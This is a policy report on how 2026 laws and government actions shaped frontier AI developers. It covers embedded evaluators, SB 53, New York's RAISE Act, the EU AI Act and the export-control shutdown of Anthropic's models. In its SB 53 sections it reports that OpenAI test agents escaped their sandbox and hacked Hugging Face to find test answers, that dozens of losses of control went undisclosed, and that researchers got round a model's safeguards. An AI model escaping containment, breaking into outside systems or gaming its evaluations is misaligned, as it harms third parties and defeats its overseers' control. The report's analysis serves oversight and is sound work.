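Two of the signatories had already gone further than the accord asks. Earlier in 2026, outside evaluators had worked on single projects. In February and March, METR studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such statements are useful because readers can't judge how much a redaction matters without seeing what was removed.

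In May METR (2026) published an outside review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, and an updated version that accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the evidence it used, including five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Reviewers working from such evidence can find errors in an argument, but they may never learn about a problem that the company hasn't noticed or mentioned.

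Anthropic's arrangement of 15 October was meant to go deeper. *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Although Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its August risk report, it cannot veto reports by these six staff and can only require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

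OpenAI announced its own agreements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and Goodfire (which studies their internal workings). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. OpenAI has admitted more organisations than Anthropic, which should bring a wider range of methods. But the agreed scope could be a serious limit if an assessor finds signs of trouble in a part of the company it has no right to examine.

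Staff who work inside a company can see how it uses its models from day to day, including agents that customers never encounter, and can compare what managers claim with what engineers do. Neither Wang and colleagues' scores nor a yearly audit of documents can show this. Both companies may argue that they have already met the accord's third layer, since it allows an "evaluator" instead of an auditor. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have announced nothing comparable.

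Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that American regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't send its examiners away, and their agency can order the bank to change what it is doing. METR has no such protection or power. Even with both, bank examiners can be too deferential. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had often deferred too much to the banks before the financial crisis.

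The arrangement with METR has already held up despite some embarrassment to Anthropic, since METR was free to disclose in November how much of its evidence Anthropic had redacted. But Anthropic redacted that evidence to keep information from competitors, so commercial interests had limited what the public could learn within weeks of the new arrangement. A right to redact that is narrow on paper may still cover the most important facts.

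These arrangements would face a harder test if evaluators found a serious fault shortly before a launch, with a rival close behind. OpenAI could ask them to delay their report until after the release, and a few weeks might be enough. Either company could agree to a narrower scope at the next renewal, much as Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before using it. The evaluators would probably keep their access through a dispute over wording, but they are much less likely to keep it if their findings would cost the company months of sales, because no law requires either company to let them in. If METR's staff had to leave Anthropic, however, the company would have to explain why to its customers and to the investors it is asking to buy its shares.

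## What binding AI laws have and have not changed

Outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI only because both companies agreed to it. But since 2023, the US federal government, California, New York and the European Union have each adopted other rules that are binding on developers of the most capable models. Most of these rules require developers to disclose what they are doing, and none caps the computing power they may use to train a model.

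| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | Largest penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, and owners of very large computing clusters | Reports to the federal government on training, security and test results | $10,000 or a year in prison | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | A published safety framework, reports on new models and reports of critical incidents | $1 million per violation | From January 2026 |
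| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same developers as in California | Nearly the same, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation from all; testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the strongest models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

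### The federal reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies for national defence. Any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its red-team tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The White House said in January 2024 that it had used the act to compel these reports.

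The order itself contained no penalty, but the 1950 act sets a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilfully ignoring such a demand. The government never published the reports, so outsiders can't tell whether officials learned anything useful from them or whether any developer changed its plans.

There is no sign that the duty made anyone train a smaller model. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that no model released while the order was in force had passed its threshold of 10^26 training operations. xAI's Grok 3, released a month after President Trump revoked the order, was probably the first to pass it. The threshold was deliberately set higher than anything on the market in 2023, so the order mostly prepared for later models.

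### California's SB 53

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) copied the federal compute threshold, and it counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report when it deploys a new model, with basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. This is little burden for a company that has just trained a frontier model.

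Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have several further duties:

- They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year.
- Their reports on new models must summarise the tests for catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part.
- They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The default is every three months, but a developer may choose another reasonable schedule.
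- They must give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

The framework must cover ten topics, including the use of outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum level of safety for models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures.

SB 53's main contribution is to make a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. These penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that skips its report faces none under this part of the law.

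Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, the month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its firm promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented this. The law may also discourage ambitious promises, because a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one.

The maximum penalty is also small. In 2025 Anthropic took in $1 million roughly every two hours. A developer probably has more to fear from the publicity of a lawsuit and the internal documents it could expose than from the penalty.

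The first public accusation came within six weeks, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the safeguards were not required for this model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but announced no case. The dispute shows a weakness of enforcing rules that companies write for themselves, since a company can benefit from having written an unclear requirement.

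Attorney General Rob Bonta was preparing for more cases of this kind. He told reporters that month that he was "beefing up" his office's AI expertise, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

### An attack that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face six months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had switched off its models' safety filters to measure how well the models could hack. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the only service connecting their test environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. According to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August hearing, the agents carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

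SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It recognises only four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

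The attack injured nobody and caused far less than the $1 billion in damage that the law counts as catastrophic, so only the clause on deception could have applied. That clause excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads this as ruling out the kind of test that OpenAI was running. The exclusion looks narrower, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But a prosecutor would still have to prove both the deception and the increased risk of catastrophe.

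The weights clause has a similar gap. If a foreign spy copied a frontier model's weights without hurting anyone, the clause would not require the developer to report it, although the same law requires the developer to describe how it protects its weights.

A broader definition might not have brought a timely warning in July. The reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI says it learned of this one days later from Hugging Face, which had already shut the intrusion down on its own. A reporting duty is of limited use if the developer doesn't monitor its own agents.

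The number of incidents companies have reported under SB 53 is also not publicly known, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state's first anonymised summary is not due before 1 January 2027.

### Enforcement under general law

State officials responded to the attack mainly with laws that are not specific to AI. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes an investigation into whether OpenAI broke Alabama's consumer protection laws. California opened its own inquiry and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

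California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful" business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards, which is close to what SB 53 forbids.

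OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his inquiry. The complaint says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI said in August that the July attack had not affected its customers' data, and that it was isolating its tests better and monitoring them more closely.

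The suit asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people the company misled, and reach a much larger sum. The court order Bonta wants matters more because it could change how OpenAI tests its models.

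This episode partly supports the free-market argument that existing law covers AI's harms, because general law applied to an incident that the AI statute had missed. But the suit came four months after the attack, and the state says it still doesn't have a full list of incidents. Even if Bonta wins, general law will have worked slowly and after the fact, and only because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and made it public.

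The attack also led OpenAI to ask California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, a bill it had lobbied against in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted compulsory monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The head of a company that sells AI control systems told him that such rules could become a "moat" against smaller rivals but might still be necessary. Their effect on start-ups would depend largely on whether California kept the $500 million revenue threshold.

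Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to develop AI safety regulations, two years after he vetoed a tougher bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, he announced the next steps towards "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Such standards would go beyond SB 53, which lets companies set their own. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI policy well outside the state.

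### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law has already followed California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

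Amendments to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. They also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for the fuller set of duties and delayed enforcement until January 2027. The bill that the legislature originally passed would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this provision, which was the one most likely to delay a release.

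New York's RAISE Act, like California's SB 53, will require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, instead of to the attorney general. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that the office can write its own rules, which could eventually make New York stricter than California. For now there are no violations or reports to examine, and a developer that already complies with SB 53 has little more to do than meet the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

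### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union regulates many more models. Since August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the European market have had to document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of some open models are exempt from some of these requirements. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

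The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning its effects could spread widely through the European market. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Unlike the American state laws, the Act sets no revenue threshold for these duties, so they would also apply to a small company that trained such a model.

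A voluntary code of practice offers companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the law and has to demonstrate that it does in some other way.

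Signatories to the safety chapter give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each covered model before its European release. They also promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches within days, even if no one is hurt. An attack like the one on Hugging Face therefore fits Europe's definition of an incident better than California's. However, the Act applies to models on the European market, and one of the models involved in July was unreleased. A European association of small technology firms complained that Europe's response had been "silence".

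The Commission could not fine model providers until 2 August 2026. In the year before that, the AI Office could engage with companies but not compel them, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The Office can now demand information, inspect models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). On Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, 3% is $138 million. The powers apply wherever the company is based, and refusing a request for information can bring a fine by itself, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes.

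Officials have been slow to use these powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers the first tool of choice and says that, in one important way, "nothing changes in August". By early December, no fine or recall of a frontier model was on the public record. The dialogues might have changed how developers test their models, but the Commission hasn't published enough about them for outsiders to judge.

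Staffing may also limit enforcement. In July the AI Office had 145 employees, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more employees. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early use of the powers, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Political pressure is another constraint. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with consequences.

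### Products that reached Europe late

Critics of European regulation can point to a pattern of delayed AI products, but most of the well-known delays happened before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began.

| Product | Delay in the EU | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Arrived in July 2023, months after its American release | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | Meta paused its launch in June 2024 and introduced a limited version in March 2025 | Data protection |
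| Apple Intelligence | Arrived on iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | Competition law |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Meta withheld them in 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation, chiefly data protection |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | Arrived in February 2025, almost three months late | OpenAI did not blame a single law |

Europeans lost months of access to these products, which is a drawback of regulation. But the GDPR and the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, caused most of the delay. A duty to test a model for dangerous abilities raises different questions from a rule on using people's posts as training data. The companies also had reasons to emphasise the law, since blaming it for a delay puts pressure on European officials and can hide the fact that a product is unfinished.

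There is little public evidence that a developer has withheld a frontier model from Europe because of the AI Act's systemic-risk duties. Companies don't normally explain their launch dates publicly, so short delays could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Training runs, internal use and release dates

As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, no law has limited the size of a training run. Crossing 10^25 or 10^26 operations brings extra duties, but a company that fulfils them can train as large a model as it can afford. A developer could stop just short of a threshold to avoid the duties. If many did, models would cluster just below it, but outsiders can't check for this because the leading American developers no longer disclose their training compute.

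SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of using unreleased models internally, but it doesn't limit that use. OpenAI was subject to this duty when the attack on Hugging Face happened. The law plainly did not ensure adequate monitoring, though OpenAI might have been even less careful without it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 could have started work on compulsory audits and on preventing incidents like this. He may be right about the audits, which would have begun in 2026. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but OpenAI could not have used that ability against an attack it hadn't noticed.

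In August, OpenAI paused part of its internal work on a model called Astra after finding that the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company said its new safeguards took "substantial engineering work", used a meaningful amount of computing power and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is the clearest statement by a developer that safety measures slow research, and it weakens the claim that precautions impose little burden. But OpenAI took these measures after its own agents had escaped, and SB 53 did not specify them. They are therefore better evidence of the burden a stricter law might impose than of the burden the present law imposes.

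Release dates show no obvious slowdown either. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol by July, while Anthropic released several new Claude models. SB 53 imposes no waiting period, because a developer can publish its report when it releases the model. No American law required the most notable delay of the year. Anthropic chose to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and infrastructure organisations so that they could repair critical software before wider release.

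### Growth before and after each law

Investment and revenue grew very quickly, which suggests that these laws did not seriously hold back frontier AI. Private AI investment in the United States rose from about $67 billion in 2023 to $109 billion in 2024, when Biden's reporting duty was in force all year.

Trump's revocation of that duty in January 2025 allows a rough test in the other direction. If reporting had been a heavy burden, the largest developers should have grown noticeably faster once it was gone. OpenAI's own figures for annualised revenue and computing capacity are:

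| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | $2 billion | $6 billion | More than $20 billion |
| Growth over the year before | | 3 times | At least 3.3 times |
| Computing capacity | 0.2 gigawatts | 0.6 gigawatts | 1.9 gigawatts |
| Growth over the year before | | 3 times | 3.2 times |

Growth was about the same with the duty as without it. The EU's duties for general-purpose models also began in August 2025, and OpenAI's growth had not visibly fallen by the end of the year. Anthropic reported roughly $800 billion of spending commitments ten months after California's SB 53 took effect, which would be surprising if it seriously feared the state's regulation.

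These figures show that disclosure laws have not stopped or drastically slowed frontier AI, but they can't rule out a small effect. If regulation had reduced OpenAI's 2025 revenue by 2%, the company would have lost about $400 million, but that loss would be undetectable in a series that more than triples in a year. The figures also don't show how requiring approval before release would affect growth, because none of these laws requires it.

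### Why the effects are hard to isolate

Frontier developers were already doing much of what the laws require. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had voluntarily made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice. Anthropic had been publishing safety policies for more than two years when it published a compliance framework for the law in December 2025. OpenAI's framework also predates SB 53, but the company has been legally obliged to follow it since January, so an outsider can't tell whether the framework or the legal obligation mattered more in the pause on Astra.

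Comparing places doesn't solve the problem, because a law in one place can change what companies do elsewhere. A company that tests a model to comply with EU rules doesn't need to repeat the work for California, and it sells the tested model in Texas as well. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". If this effect is strong, the AI Act could have changed how every developer behaves without producing any difference between Europe and America.

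Companies also react to laws that don't yet exist. A developer that expects strict rules may adopt some precautions early or ask for rules that suit it. When OpenAI endorsed California's new auditing laws in September, it also urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). State laws have remained enforceable despite the threat of federal preemption, but as Schmidt points out, companies may hesitate to spend money complying with a law that a court could soon strike down.

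The best available measure of delay is the gap between a product's American and European release dates. Researchers could compare how that gap changed after August 2025 for models trained with more than 10^25 operations and for the same companies' smaller models. Data protection and competition law would affect both groups, so a larger change for the biggest models would point to the AI Act's stricter duties. Researchers would also need the companies' internal launch records, because the largest models might arrive late for technical reasons or because of a chip shortage.

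Governments already hold the most useful evidence of how the laws have affected safety. California could compare the incidents that developers reported under SB 53 with the longer lists that investigators obtain by subpoena, and check whether the gap shrinks from year to year. Officials already know of more than 50 losses of control that OpenAI had not made public. Anyone could run a simpler test, without secret records, by counting how many frontier models had safety documentation on the day of release before January 2026 and how many have had it since. Google published this documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available in 2025, a delay that SB 53 would now forbid.

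## Government control of model releases without a safety statute

No US AI safety law in force in 2026 let officials stop the release of a frontier model. But in June the federal government forced Anthropic to take its two most capable models offline and persuaded OpenAI to keep a new model from the public for almost two weeks. It relied on export controls and private requests, which companies found harder to predict than a published rule.

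### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order on frontier models concerns one kind of danger, AI that is very good at hacking. Its full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with four parts:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
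3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. Developers and officials together choose those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model early to repair their own systems.

The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. The White House had said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models and called such oversight "government overreach", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

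Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the final decision on coverage belongs to the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than to a civilian body. The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian regulator, but it also exploits software flaws to spy, so its interests can differ from the public's.

Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* contains that draft, which would have allowed government access for up to 90 days and had the same clause against licensing. The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Lawfare. David Sacks, who no longer worked at the White House, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could help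 China catch up, and that a voluntary system might one day become mandatory. He then secured the shorter window, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

Raschka puts the public American lead at 93 days. The change cut the longest possible review from nearly the whole lead to about a third of that lead.

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but other developers could not read the rules that might apply to them. Nolan reports that the list of trusted partners is also secret.

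Some of the framework's contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither clearly. During the review, developers would store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. The framework excludes open-weight models, which spares small companies that build on them but also leaves out the models for which a check before release matters most.

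### How export controls took two models offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power against Anthropic.

- 9 June: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for cyberdefence.
- 12 June: Commerce required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic disabled both for everyone.
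- 26 June: Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. OpenAI began a restricted preview of GPT-5.6 on the same day.
- 30 June: Commerce lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day.
- 9 July: OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public.

The directive arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic staff. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too. The NSA's hacking testers also lost access to Mythos because they used it through Anthropic's partner programme, according to an official cited by Defense One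 (2026).

Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, withdrawing Fable did very little to keep these capabilities from attackers.

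Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government has not published evidence to refute it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked who did the analysis, he pointed to the federal AI testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

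To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. It promised the government earlier access to important new models, computing power, and staff to help with testing. The order had made such cooperation optional, but Anthropic offered it while its best models were unavailable to most customers.

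### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a separate regulation that allows controls on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

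Neither power fits the letter well. The second concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which would hardly be needed if the department already had that power.

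Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why access to the model may not be an export. Giving a foreign national controlled technology inside the United States can count as one, but only if somebody "releases" the technology. A customer who types a question into Fable sees the answer but not the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But export rules exclude compiled software from this kind of control, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

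The essay also notes that a Biden-era rule would have created an export category for model weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in 2025, giving up a published control that might have been a firmer starting point.

### A request to OpenAI

According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, the first time officials had made such a request before an American model's release. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Although OpenAI received no order, it agreed and shared its partners' names with the government. It wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that this arrangement should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyberdefenders and others.

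*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead after more tests by the federal centre. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was right about the law, but OpenAI was deciding whether to agree while its main competitor's models were offline under a government order. In July Kessler openly linked the two, telling Congress that companies that did not follow the voluntary route now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

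By then executives at frontier developers had told Politico that this improvised control was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*). They wanted a formal framework. Much of the industry had backed Trump because he promised to leave AI alone.

The complaint is fair about withdrawing products. Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on their models but did not let officials remove one from the market, and his export rule covered model weights, not ordinary customers' use. But executives have a commercial reason to exaggerate, and the restrictions lasted less than three weeks. A permanent licensing system could delay far more releases than the two June interventions did.

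### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government had already used its security powers against Anthropic, for a reason that had little to do with dangerous releases. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses" of its models, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026). Anthropic, then the only company supplying AI for the Pentagon's classified systems, wanted the contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. When it refused to give way, Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk". This label, rarely applied to American companies, discourages the military and its contractors from using a supplier's products.

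Anthropic sued and got conflicting results. In August a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2 to 1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. Because the two decisions concern different statutes, Anthropic can win one case and remain designated under the other law.

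The government has not treated the risk consistently. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, personally approved letting Anthropic keep supplying the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The agency did not have enough new chips to run rival models on its classified networks, and Mythos could run on older chips.

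A military customer may reasonably refuse a supplier whose conditions it dislikes, but here the government went further and punished a company for keeping a restriction on its models. Officials who are given wide discretion over AI for the sake of safety may use it to remove safeguards.

### The reported pause in cryptography research

In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the request was already weeks old. By then the companies had privately found the weaknesses they announced on 5 December.

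VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that Google had also reported progress, though less, and that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. It is unclear whether every company agreed to pause. VandeHei also reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several", though he does not identify them. He likens this to a secret regulatory regime.

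The NSA has since denied the reports that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). No published order exists that could settle the matter. If the reports are right, the request went further than the June restrictions because it affected what companies could study as well as what they could sell, which no American AI safety law does.

### The independence of the testing centre

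The federal testing centre helped decide when both companies could resume wide release, so its independence matters. It is part of the Commerce Department, and the administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites an October report of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to science office director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November the Associated Press found that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for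 AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Closer ties could speed up decisions, and a White House official blamed coordination problems for the October plan. But Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Testers who answer to them may find it hard to report that a restriction their bosses want is unnecessary, or that a model their bosses want released is dangerous. The centre was never fully independent, since Lutnick, who signed the letter to Anthropic, already oversaw it. The end of publication is at least as worrying as the new reporting lines, because published results would give outsiders some way to notice political pressure.

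### Discretion compared with a statute

| | Discretion as officials used it in 2026 | A safety statute |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Secret thresholds and as little as 90 minutes' notice | Published duties, though the wording may be vague |
| Equal treatment | Officials compelled one developer and asked another | The same duties for every developer above a threshold |
| Review by courts | Limited for export orders, and almost none for requests | Usually available, but often slow |
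| Speed | Hours | Years to pass, then as fast as the law allows |

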